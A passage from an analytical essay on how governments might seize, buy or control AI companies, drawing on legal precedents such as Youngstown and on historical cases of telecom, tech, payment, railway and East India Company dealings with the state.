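In that case, the government acted to protect jobs at a steel plant. A shareholder government may well be strict about whatever its voters or generals want and lenient about risks that are expensive to prevent. In an AI company, that could mean less testing before a release and more pressure to drop a ban on surveillance. Separating ownership from safety oversight would help. A fund could hold non-voting shares and pay dividends to the public, while an independent agency with no stake in the share price oversaw safety.

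Sanders's office cites Norway's national fund as a precedent, but that fund invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government doesn't regulate the companies it holds shares in. Sanders's fund would hold shares in American companies, which the US government regulates.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The president cannot take over a company merely because the country needs its products. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a steelworkers' strike would leave the military short of weapons. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers but had to follow the government's instructions.

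The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and Truman's role as commander in chief did not extend to taking over factories at home to settle a labor dispute. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and rejected the idea.

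Courts today rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion than on the majority opinion. Jackson thought that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. He put the steel seizure in the last category. Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting, thought that Truman had only kept the mills running until Congress could decide, and had reported to Congress at once. Vinson's worry about a stoppage was realistic, since the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days after the ruling.

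A president who wanted to seize an AI company today would have even less legal support than Truman had in one respect, because the Defense Production Act no longer includes the power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers had considered too slow. However, part of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders for "articles or materials". A data center resembles a plant, but it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an article or a material.

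*Youngstown* restrains a president acting alone, but it would not block a seizure that Congress had clearly authorized by law. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Cairo Review describes this as an early sign of contingency planning.

A company can also win in court too late. In 1952, a trial judge ruled for the steel companies three weeks after the seizure, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case. The government gave the mills back after eight weeks, and the companies had lost little. Officials who held an AI company's computers for that long could copy its model, and returning the computers would not undo that.

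### What the government would have to pay

Even when a statute authorizes the taking of private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation. Courts usually award fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They base the award on the owner's loss, so although a model may be worth far more to an army than to any customer, its owner can't charge the government for the difference.

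Anthropic reached a value of $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. At that value, a 5% stake is worth $87.5 billion, almost $40 billion more than the $48.25 billion Deutscher calculated for July. Buying the whole company would cost roughly a third of what the federal government collects in a year.

If the government bought Anthropic for $1.75 trillion and the company kept half of its value under state ownership, the lasting loss would be $875 billion. Congress would still have to find the full $1.75 trillion first, and voters might reasonably ask why most of it should go to existing shareholders.

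Temporary seizures cost much less. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay a company whose mine it had held for several months to prevent a wartime strike. The award of $2,241.26 covered losses from a wage increase that the government had approved.

A government that wanted only Anthropic's model might also get it cheaply. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government might have to compensate Anthropic for copying its model's weights. But Anthropic would still have the weights and its other customers. If the government used the copy only for military work, the loss Anthropic could prove might be little more than the fee it would have charged the military.

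Compensation offers even less protection to a company in trouble. In 2008 the government rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan and demanded almost 80% of the company in return. A federal judge later found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded nothing to the shareholders who sued, because their stock would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court then rejected the shareholders' claim because only AIG could bring it. An AI company that had borrowed heavily and could not pay its bills would be in a similar position.

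Sanders's plan tries to avoid compensation by using a tax, since a government owes nothing in return for a lawful one. Half of Anthropic would be worth $875 billion at its November valuation. The companies would probably argue that the tax was in fact a taking that requires compensation, or that it was a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. No court has ruled on a tax quite like this.

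Compensation therefore makes taking a whole company expensive but does little to protect its right to make its own decisions. The government paid nothing for the golden share it received from Nippon Steel, because the company granted it in exchange for permission to complete a purchase. An AI developer could similarly give the government a veto in return for a power connection or an export license, and no court would assess the veto's value.

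### The democratic case for public ownership

Sanders's office argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, so the public should own part of it and have a say in how fast it develops. His bill would give the voting shares to a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This addresses one complaint about companies checking a government by refusing its demands, which is that nobody elected the executives who decide what a model may do.

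Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The United States has nationalized nuclear technology in the past. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. However, uranium had few commercial customers in 1946, while millions of people and businesses already use AI models.

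Some AI executives agree with part of the argument. Altman met Sanders to discuss a public fund, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, and Amodei has written that the main challenge will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". But people can share in the money without controlling the companies, for instance through ordinary taxes or non-voting shares, and can use safety laws to control companies they don't own. Public ownership therefore needs a further justification, such as a belief that laws will always lag behind the technology or that companies will lobby to weaken them.

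Critics quoted by The Center Square expect Sanders's bill to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Existing companies would struggle to leave if the executive used its powers to stop them, but founders could start new ones elsewhere. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or public ownership, though this pattern doesn't show that the calls are wrong.

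Sanders's commission would hold half the shares of every leading AI company, which is a more serious problem for anyone worried about abuse of power. A president who could dismiss its members, or persuade them to cooperate, would gain influence over all those companies at once. A company could then hardly refuse a government demand that the commission supported. Control by an elected government is more legitimate than control by a few executives, but it protects people less if that government is breaking the law. The bill could reduce this risk by giving members fixed terms, letting them vote only on safety and requiring them to publish every instruction they give a company.

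### A government project or gradual control

In 2024 forecasters disagreed about how much control the US government would take over AI companies. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that a government project to build superintelligence would begin by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no startup could protect such a technology from foreign spies, and that it needed a chain of command more accountable than a private chief executive. He expected companies to join more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than soldiers to seize the laboratories.

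*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke 2024), which predicted gradual government control of private companies, has been more accurate so far. The leading US developers remain private and separate, but the government has gained influence over how they release models and handle some of their research. The process has been less orderly than one policy following another. Officials threatened Anthropic with both exclusion and compulsion on the same day, and later gave it about 90 minutes to cut off foreigners' access to two models. The Cairo Review similarly expects government control to grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

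Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and parts of his prediction look more plausible now than in 2024. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine their cryptography work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. That arrangement would closely resemble the project he described, but only in one narrow field.

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington further:

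- a model with dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology or autonomous research
- a training run or release that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

It describes Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the general public as an early version of the dangerous-model trigger. But it argues that a takeover would be hard to carry out, because the companies are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and customers. It predicts that they will come to resemble defense contractors, with private owners, cleared staff, mandatory reporting and a duty to put the government first in an emergency.

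In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and colleagues (2024) considered whether Western developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be merged. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can. They thought a merger could reduce racing among these developers but might also provoke China to race harder. Their greatest concern was that a single project would concentrate power, because no rival would have comparable AI and fewer independent people could check the project's leaders. They favored work on safeguards that would help whether there was one project or several.

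That concern is untested because no merger has happened. In the Pentagon dispute of February 2026, Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and keep selling to everyone else, although the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. After a merger into a single project under government control, engineers could still object or resign, but there would be no separate company to refuse.

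## Whether market power helps technology companies resist

People disagree about whether a few very large AI developers or many smaller ones would better resist a government. AI companies have too short a history to settle the question, but telephone, internet and payment companies have handled government demands, mostly for surveillance, for decades, and some of those demands are now public.

### Why large companies might resist better

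In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Rozenshtein argues that the large companies that stand between the government and people's data, such as Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, have both the motive and the means to limit what investigators get. A company can insist on correct legal procedure and go to court. It can redesign a product so that the company cannot comply, for example by encrypting phones without keeping a key. It can also campaign for policy changes.

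Size helps a technology company resist government demands. A good legal team costs about the same whether a company has a million customers or a billion, and a rich company can survive a lost contract. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* article, adds that a large company receives demands from so many government offices that it can recognize an unusual demand. Its customers usually don't know when the government has asked for their data, so they can't sue.

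Microsoft used this advantage in 2016, when it complained in court that prosecutors routinely attached secrecy orders to their demands. The orders often had no end date, which meant Microsoft could never tell the customer. The next year the Justice Department told its lawyers to seek such orders only when necessary and for a defined time, and Microsoft dropped the case.

Large companies also have a commercial motive to resist. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how heavily government surveillance involved American technology companies. Predictions of the business they would lose, mostly from foreign customers, ranged from $35 billion to $180 billion. Fighting the government in public was one way to win those customers back.

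Resistance can matter even when the company loses, because if it demands a court order, a judge sees a request that officials might otherwise have settled by telephone. Rozenshtein therefore thinks that large companies strengthen the checks that already exist inside government, but he doesn't treat them as representatives of the public. *Cooperation or Resistance?* quotes his warning that their views on surveillance are often idiosyncratic and that the market does not bring policy into line with what most people want.

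### Why a concentrated market might help the state

Fifteen years earlier, Birnhack and Elkin-Koren (2003) had argued nearly the opposite in *The Invisible Handshake*. In their account, the US government left the running of the internet to private companies in the 1990s, while courts and Congress made rules that favored the biggest of them. In 2000, for example, a court stopped a small company from automatically searching eBay's listings to compare them with those on other auction sites. By May 2001, eBay was taking 64.3% of online auction revenue. When the government wanted to watch what people did online after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it could go to a handful of companies that kept good records and had permanent addresses.

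They write that a market with few gatekeepers is "more easily governed", which gives the state a reason to want the gatekeepers to keep their power. Their best example is a talk at a cybercrime conference in which eBay's director of law enforcement relations offered to give investigators information without a subpoena. But eBay also wanted the police to help it fight fraud, and a small auction site would have wanted the same. The example shows that a dominant company may be glad to help, but not that it helps because it is dominant.

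In *Old School/New School Speech Regulation*, the legal scholar Jack Balkin (2014) contrasts the old method of punishing speakers with a newer one, in which governments work through search engines, payment systems and other intermediaries. Governments offer these companies benefits such as legal immunity, and many companies help without any threat because they want to avoid trouble. A company told to block some of its users also has little reason to defend them, since losing a few strangers barely affects its business.

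Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) describes how this cooperation grows. A company builds better tools for monitoring its users, partly for its own purposes. It can then no longer say it is unable to do what a government asks, so it receives more demands and builds better tools to meet them. V, the value of a firm's cooperation, was fixed in the earlier calculation, but on Balkin's account it rises with each act of compliance.

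Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, make a similar argument about international networks. New members of a network tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but the hubs also give states power. A state can read what passes through a hub or stop others from using it, which they call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

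Few organizations are harder to replace than SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, yet it has repeatedly given way to governments. After September 2001 American agencies used its data to find organizations that funded terrorists, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed it into cutting off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again in 2018, after the United States restored sanctions that the European Union opposed.

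But Farrell and Newman think a state can exploit a hub only if it also has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions suited to using it. The United States had both for payments. On the internet, it could make companies hand over data, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another country. A concentrated market is therefore dangerous only when combined with particular laws, which reformers can change more easily than they can break up a network.

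### When the government asked without a court order

In August 1945, US Army codebreakers wanted to keep receiving copies of international telegrams, as they had during the war. Three companies carried most of this traffic: Western Union, ITT and RCA, which the Navy had helped to create. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that reported in 1976, described how the Army recruited them. ITT flatly refused. Western Union agreed, provided the attorney general did not rule the arrangement illegal. The Army then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT changed its mind, and RCA joined too.

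The companies knew their legal ground was weak and asked for protection. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured executives that the Truman administration would not prosecute them. The arrangement, later known as Project SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA and lasted until 1975. At the project's height, NSA analysts selected about 150,000 messages a month. The companies were large and had good lawyers, but the Army needed to persuade only three. The small number also gave the Army an argument to use on ITT that would have been weaker if ITT had been one of thirty holdouts.

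After the attacks of 2001, the NSA again wanted help, and officials had good reason to fear another attack. AT&T, one of the country's largest carriers, began cooperating within days of the surveillance program's start that October. In leaked documents cited in *Cooperation or Resistance?*, the NSA praised the company as "highly collaborative" and credited the partnership with access to an enormous amount of internet traffic. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, revealed a room in an AT&T building in San Francisco that seemed to exist only to copy that traffic. The program had no clear legal basis until 2008, when Congress authorized it and gave the companies immunity for their past cooperation. Rozenshtein names Verizon as another participant. Western Union also began cooperating informally again, a generation after its role in SHAMROCK caused a scandal.

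Qwest, a much smaller carrier with about 14 million local customers in 14 western states, refused the NSA's request for its customers' call records. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that Qwest's lawyers had told the agency to get approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that oversees such surveillance, but the NSA would not. The agency reportedly pointed out that Qwest's rivals were cooperating and hinted that the company could lose classified contracts if it refused.

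Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later said that the company did lose contracts after he turned down an NSA request in February 2001, which would place the first request before the September 11 attacks. He said this while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007. No court has established whether the NSA retaliated.

Qwest refused, while the larger companies AT&T and Verizon agreed. Qwest's refusal only partly protected its customers, because a call from Denver to New York presumably also left a record with the New York carrier.

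### When the government had a legal order

In August 2005 the Justice Department sent four companies similar subpoenas for data on what people searched for, to help it defend a law meant to keep pornography away from children. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL handed over data without objecting. Google, the leading American search engine, refused, and in January 2006 the department asked a court to make it comply. Google argued that the request was too broad and that the data could identify users. The judge let it withhold part of what the government wanted.

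All four companies were large and faced the same kind of demand at the same time, so their size can't easily explain why three gave in. Google, which refused, launched a censored Chinese search engine within days of its refusal becoming public, and human rights groups condemned it for doing so. *Cooperation or Resistance?* suggests that Google fought the demand at home at least partly to restore its reputation. That is plausible but hard to prove, since Google also had trade secrets to protect.

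Yahoo went much further in 2007. A new law let the government order communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each. Yahoo, then among the largest email providers, refused and argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It lost in April 2008. The government then asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week. After twelve weeks the total would have exceeded $7 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for 2007. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August.

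Wealth gives a company little protection against a fine that doubles every week. Yahoo also couldn't ask its users for support, because the case was secret. The public did not learn that Yahoo had brought the case until 2013, and by then many people had assumed from Snowden's leaks that the company had cooperated willingly.

Lavabit had almost none of Yahoo's resources. Ladar Levison ran the encrypted email service in Texas for about 400,000 users, one of whom was Snowden. In June 2013 the FBI, which was investigating the leak, got an order to record whom one account was writing to, and when. It then demanded the encryption keys for the whole service, which would have exposed everyone else's traffic. Levison offered to collect the one user's records himself, but prosecutors rejected the offer as inadequate. He had no lawyer at an early hearing. He later delivered the keys as eleven pages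 of tiny print, which nobody could practically type in. A judge fined him $5,000 a day, and after two days he handed over usable keys and shut the company down. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty, mainly because he had not raised his best arguments in time.

Levison had no shareholders to answer to, so he could close the business on principle, which the board of a large company could hardly do. But closing was the only effective way he had left to refuse, and it hurt his customers. A company with a legal department would at least have made its arguments at the right stage.

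Apple's dispute with the FBI is the strongest evidence that size helps a company resist a government. In December 2015, Syed Farook and Tashfeen Malik murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had Farook's iPhone and a judge's order that Apple help disable its security features. The phone was relevant evidence, and Apple did not deny that it could do the work. It had complied with at least 70 earlier orders under the same law. This time Apple, which had just reported a yearly profit of $53 billion, refused and fought the order in court. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers explaining why. Almost half of Americans took Apple's side.

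Rozenshtein calls this a surprise victory and doubts that a telephone company could have managed it during the Cold War. The victory was limited, because the FBI got into the phone with someone else's help in March 2016 and dropped the case. Apple avoided a precedent and did not have to write the software, but the government still got what it wanted from that phone.

### Apple and the British government

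In January 2025 the British Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data under Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud storage so that even Apple can't read it. Because of this encryption, police with a valid warrant for a suspect's backup can still get nothing useful. A court filing later showed that the order would have covered customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

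The order was a technical capability notice, which its recipient may not reveal. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* reports that disclosure can bring criminal penalties. News of the order leaked anyway, and in February Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain. The Record notes that Apple could not confirm why, but the company said it had never built a back door and never would. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government argued that even the existence of the case had to stay secret, but on April 7 the tribunal let the basic facts become public (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2025).

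In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. That October the tribunal dismissed Apple's case without ruling on whether a government may demand such access at all. It cited a "change in circumstances", according to Greenberg, who expected the dispute to continue. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that the Home Office had already issued a second order, limited to British users.

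Apple's size clearly helped it resist. It could withdraw a feature from Britain without losing much business, and its own government objected on behalf of American customers. Apple kept its promise never to build a back door, but much of the harm fell on its British customers, and the British government still gained something from the refusal. Without the extra encryption, Apple can read far more of these customers' backups, and must produce them when police have the right warrant. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that the company gave existing users time to switch the setting off.

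### How three payment companies cut off WikiLeaks

A company's power to refuse can also serve a government. On November 28, 2010, several newspapers and WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, began releasing material from about 250,000 confidential US diplomatic cables. Officials had a legitimate interest in protecting diplomatic secrets, but the First Amendment almost certainly prevented them from getting a court to suppress the cables. *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act* (Benkler, 2011) describes what happened next.

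The day before the release, the State Department had sent WikiLeaks a letter saying that the law had been broken, but not explicitly accusing WikiLeaks of breaking it. On December 1 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, urged companies to stop serving the site. Five companies did so within a week, though none had received a legal order. Amazon removed WikiLeaks's files the same day. EveryDNS, which directed visitors to the site's address, stopped on December 2. PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks on December 4, and one of its vice presidents cited the State Department's letter as the reason. MasterCard followed on December 6 and Visa on December 7.

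WikiLeaks easily got around the companies that stopped providing its hosting and domain name. It moved its files to France and, when a French minister objected, to Sweden. The Swiss registry Switch kept its Swiss address working, and volunteers set up thousands of copies of the site. But WikiLeaks had no such alternative for payments, and it apparently lost 80% to 90% of its revenue in the first two months after payment companies cut it off. Visa and Mastercard later cut off Backpage, the website in *Backpage v. Dart*, in much the same way.

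The comparison between web hosts and payment companies is unusually clean because both faced the same political pressure over the same target in the same month. WikiLeaks could replace its web hosts because there were many of them in many countries, but a few companies handled most online payments. Benkler concludes that persuading two or three payment companies was enough.

He accepts officials' denials that they privately threatened or cajoled the companies, and thinks the companies probably believed they were acting in the national interest. Not every large firm joined in. Google kept WikiLeaks in its search results, and Twitter would not hand over documents without a subpoena. A company's size did not determine how it responded, but the payment companies' response mattered more because there were so few of them.

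### What the cases have in common

| Company | Position at the time | Legal order? | Public at the time? | Response | What the government got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union, ITT and RCA, 1945–75 | Carried most international telegrams | No | No | Complied | Copies of telegrams |
| AT&T, from 2001 | One of the largest US carriers | No court order | No | Complied | Bulk internet traffic |
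| Qwest, from 2001 | Regional carrier | No | No | Refused | Nothing from Qwest |
| Google, 2005–06 | Leading US search engine | Subpoena | Yes | Fought | Part of the data |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Leading email provider | Yes | No | Fought, then complied | What it had ordered |
| PayPal, MasterCard and Visa, 2010 | Handled most online payments | No | Yes | Cut off WikiLeaks | Loss of most WikiLeaks revenue |
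| Lavabit, 2013 | About 400,000 users | Yes | Only after it closed | Delayed, complied, closed | Keys to a dead service |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | $53 billion yearly profit | Yes | Yes | Fought | The phone's contents, by other means |
| Apple in Britain, from 2025 | One of the largest companies in the world | Yes | After a leak | Withdrew a feature and sued | Weaker encryption in Britain |

Some large companies resisted and others complied, and the same is true of companies in concentrated markets. Size is neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance, since AT&T complied while the smaller Qwest and Lavabit resisted. Size seems to matter more for what happens to a company after it resists. Apple came out of its fight with the FBI unharmed, while Lavabit shut down.

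The table shows companies resisting formal orders and giving in to informal requests, mostly because of which cases people remember. Every company in the table that faced a legal order fought it, and only Qwest turned down a request made without one. But companies also obey thousands of warrants a month that rarely get written about, and three companies quietly answered the 2005 subpoenas. A legal order does, however, give an unwilling company something to challenge in court.

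### Why the number of companies matters in different ways

The number of companies matters separately from the size of each, and its effect depends on how many of them the government needs.

When the government needs only one company to supply an AI model, refusal is a stronger check in a concentrated market, because the government goes without only if every possible supplier refuses. Suppose that each refuses with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The government would then go without a quarter of the time if there were two suppliers, but only about once in a thousand times if there were ten.

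Concentration helps a government that wants to cut somebody off from a service, because every company that could provide the service has to comply. Suppose that each company complies independently with probability 0.8. If there are three companies, all of them comply about half the time. If there are twenty, all of them comply about 1% of the time. WikiLeaks's files stayed online because many companies could host them, but its donations were blocked because only a few companies handled payments.

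Most surveillance fits neither description, because each company holds different people's records. A company that refuses protects its own customers whatever its rivals do. To watch everybody, the government has to persuade enough companies to cover the population. That takes fewer companies in a concentrated market, as when the Army needed only three.

These numbers are only illustrations, and in practice companies do not decide independently. ITT gave in once it knew that Western Union had agreed, so a government that wins over one company may find the next one easier to persuade. When there are few companies, each also knows that its own choice will stand out.

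A concentrated AI market could therefore both strengthen and weaken checks on government. If only three companies had leading models, they could more easily join in refusing a demand for mass surveillance. But the government could also more easily get all three to cut off a newspaper or opposition party it disliked. By then, losing access to AI might do as much harm as losing access to payments did in 2010.

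### Business model, law and publicity

Apple earns most of its money by selling devices, and strong encryption helps it sell them. A company that makes its money from advertising has to be able to read some of its users' data, so it can't offer the same encryption. Microsoft also fought for a rule that suited its business. In 2013 it refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that an American warrant did not reach them. Microsoft kept customers' data near where they lived, so it could easily obey the rule it wanted. Google and Facebook constantly moved data around the world, so the same rule would have caused them trouble. Congress settled the matter in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which made warrants cover data wherever a company stores it.

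A company can fight the government without putting its users first. In 2017, Facebook lost a court fight over search warrants in New York. That same year, Facebook, Google and Twitter supported a successful campaign by telephone and internet companies to remove their own privacy obligations to customers.

An AI company may have less financial reason to refuse a government's demands than Apple and Yahoo had. They were protecting their own customers, who could reward them for it. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, most of the people it would have protected were not its customers, though it could still gain customers who admired the decision.

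Legal protection varies more between countries than company size does. Apple could fight the FBI before an independent judge. VKontakte was Russia's largest social network, but its founder, Pavel Durov, still lost control of it after refusing government demands. The British case falls in between, since Apple could go to a tribunal but was not allowed to tell its customers why.

Publicity may have made the biggest difference for Apple. Yahoo in 2008 and Apple in 2016 were both large companies that refused a formal order on constitutional or statutory grounds, but Apple could put its case to the public, while Yahoo argued in secret and faced ruinous fines. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of publicity from differences in the law, the judges and the size of the companies. Publicity also helps a company only when the public supports its position. If most Americans had sided with the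 FBI, Cook's letter could have hurt Apple.

### Compliance that nobody counts

SHAMROCK stayed secret for about thirty years. AT&T's cooperation stayed secret for about four, and might have remained secret much longer without leaks. Resistance can be secret too, as Yahoo's was, but companies usually want their customers to know when they refuse but not when they comply.

This can badly distort the record. Suppose companies receive 100 questionable requests, refuse 10 and comply with 90. If the public hears of 8 of the refusals and 9 of the cases of compliance, companies will appear to refuse almost half the time, when they actually refuse one time in ten. Nobody knows the real figures, but the public record almost certainly overstates how often companies refuse.

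Companies sometimes accommodate a government without receiving a specific request that they could grant or refuse. In 2020 Facebook acted quickly and aggressively against false rumors about wildfires in Oregon, after a year of failures on other kinds of misinformation. Bloch-Wehba (2023) suggests that it did so because of police demands, and that law enforcement has a lasting influence on the rules and technical systems of online platforms. The rumors were interfering with emergency work, so police had a good reason to want them gone. But if a company has already written the government's needs into its rules, officials don't have to make requests that researchers could count.

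Many companies publish transparency reports, which list how many demands for data they receive and how often they comply. In the first half of 2017, Facebook received 32,716 requests from American law enforcement and produced at least some data for 85% of them. Google did so for 81% of 16,823 requests, and Twitter for 77% of 2,111. Facebook received more than fifteen times as many requests as Twitter and complied only slightly more often, which is weak evidence that size makes little difference to routine demands.

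The percentage of requests for which a company produced data is weak evidence of how much it resists. A company that hands over one phone number after fighting off a demand for a year of emails counts as having produced data. Police may send better-prepared requests to one company than to another. A company that encrypts its users' messages will produce little and may never have to refuse anyone. American companies are allowed to report national security orders only in broad ranges, and a British technical capability notice can't appear in the figures at all. The figures also leave out informal agreements like AT&T's, which matter most to this debate.

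Transparency reports could still settle some narrower questions if companies included more detail, such as how often they objected, how often they went to court and how much they withheld. Researchers could then check whether a company objects more or less often after it buys a rival, which would test the effect of concentration more directly than comparing AT&T with Apple. The best test would be the same demand sent to companies of very different sizes on the same day. The 2005 subpoenas came close, but all four recipients were large, and outsiders learned who had complied only because Google's refusal brought the matter before a judge.

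## Chartered companies, railways and arms makers under their governments

Telephone and internet companies that received surveillance demands mostly kept control of the rest of their business. A state that depends on a company for an army, a railway network or a supply of fuel may want to control much more. Older industries have a longer record of such conflicts, and some of the companies did not survive them.

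A company belongs in this comparison if private owners controlled it at the start, the state could not easily replace what it supplied, and it came into conflict with the state over a matter of policy. The outcomes fall under four codes:

- absorbed: the state took over the company or its main business
- directed while still private: the owners kept their shares, but officials made the main decisions
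- willing partner: the company chose to serve the state's policy
- independent: the company kept its own policy and the state accepted it

### The East India Company, 1773–1858

Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. Its army won control of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The British state had no administration of its own in India, so it depended on the company to hold the territory. At first ministers wanted only a share of the money, and from 1767 the company paid the government £400,000 a year.

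The company began to lose its autonomy when it ran out of cash. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal by most estimates, military costs kept rising, and a banking crisis in 1772 cut off the company's credit, so it asked the government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, suspended the annual payment, and let it ship unsold tea directly to America. In exchange, Parliament limited dividends until the company repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year named a governor-general and council for Bengal and made the directors show ministers their letters from India about government and revenue, though ministers still had little power to change what the company did.

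Ten years later the company was close to bankruptcy again, and reports of wars and extortion had turned many members of Parliament against it. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill to hand its affairs to commissioners named by Parliament. The company lobbied hard against the bill, and the House of Lords rejected it after George III let it be known that he would treat the bill's supporters as enemies. The company then backed William Pitt, whose India Act of 1784 looked milder. The directors kept their trade and their right to fill well-paid posts in India. But a new Board of Control, which included ministers, could read the company's papers on war, government and revenue and rewrite the orders it sent. Parliament also cut the duty on tea from 119% to 12.5% that year, which took business from smugglers and greatly increased the company's sales.

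In 1787 the government decided to send four more regiments to India at the company's expense, and the directors refused to pay. Parliament passed an act in 1788 declaring that the Board could make them pay. Shareholders still owned the company, but ministers could now overrule the directors on how it spent India's taxes.

From 1793 Parliament renewed the East India Company's privileges for twenty years at a time, so its opponents knew when they could next challenge them. By 1813 merchants outside London wanted to trade with India, Napoleon had shut British manufacturers out of much of Europe, and the company again needed public loans. Parliament opened the Indian trade to other British merchants that year. The company kept its monopoly on tea and on trade with China, and continued to govern India.

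When those privileges came up for renewal in 1833, supporters of free trade were much stronger. Parliament ended the remaining monopoly and made the company stop trading. Its shareholders got a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, paid out of Indian taxes, and its directors stayed on as administrators for the Crown. An 1853 act took away the directors' right to choose officials, who then had to pass competitive exams.

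In 1857 soldiers in the company's Bengal army mutinied, and rebellion spread across northern India. The next year Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown. The company had opposed the bill in a petition drafted by its employee John Stuart Mill, arguing that ministers had shared control for decades and therefore shared the blame. This was a fair point, because ministers had been able to decide policy while the company answered for the results. Shareholders collected their dividend until 1874, when the government bought them out and the company ceased to exist.

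Britain's dependence on the company probably explains why this took 85 years, but it didn't prevent any of the steps. Most of them came when the company needed a loan or a new charter. The shareholders did well throughout, which made it easier for them to accept the directors' loss of power. Parliament also had good reason to act, because a trading business with its own army was ruling millions of people. But those people had no vote under the Crown either, and their taxes paid for the dividends.

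### American railroads, 1917–1920

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 and immediately took over radio stations. It waited until late December to take over the railroads and until July 1918 to take over the telephone and telegraph companies. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, argue from this delay that the takeovers were more than an automatic response to the war.

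The railroads had quarreled for years with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that held down their rates. By the end of 1917 they were in financial trouble, and traffic bound for the Atlantic ports had brought the network close to collapse. President Wilson took control of the railroads under a wartime power that Congress had granted in 1916. The industry supported him because it had long wanted a single authority to limit competition. A law of March 1918 also promised the owners compensation based on their earlier earnings.

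The government raised rates by 28%. It also raised wages and extended the eight-hour day to all railroad workers, and the railroads ran a large deficit. After the armistice, Janson and Yoo note, the owners were in no hurry to take the railroads back, because federal managers had been more generous about rates than the commission. Unions also liked federal control, but the businesses that shipped goods by rail did not, because they were paying the higher rates.

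The 1918 law allowed federal control for only 21 months after the war, and Wilson announced that he would end it on March 1, 1920. The Senate passed a bill to merge the railroads into one company, but it met opposition in the House. The compromise returned the railroads to their owners with more protection from competition but less control over prices. It let the railroads share traffic and revenue with the commission's approval, and provided for a return of 5.5% on their investment for two years. It also let the commission set minimum as well as maximum rates, and made the most profitable lines subsidize the weaker ones.

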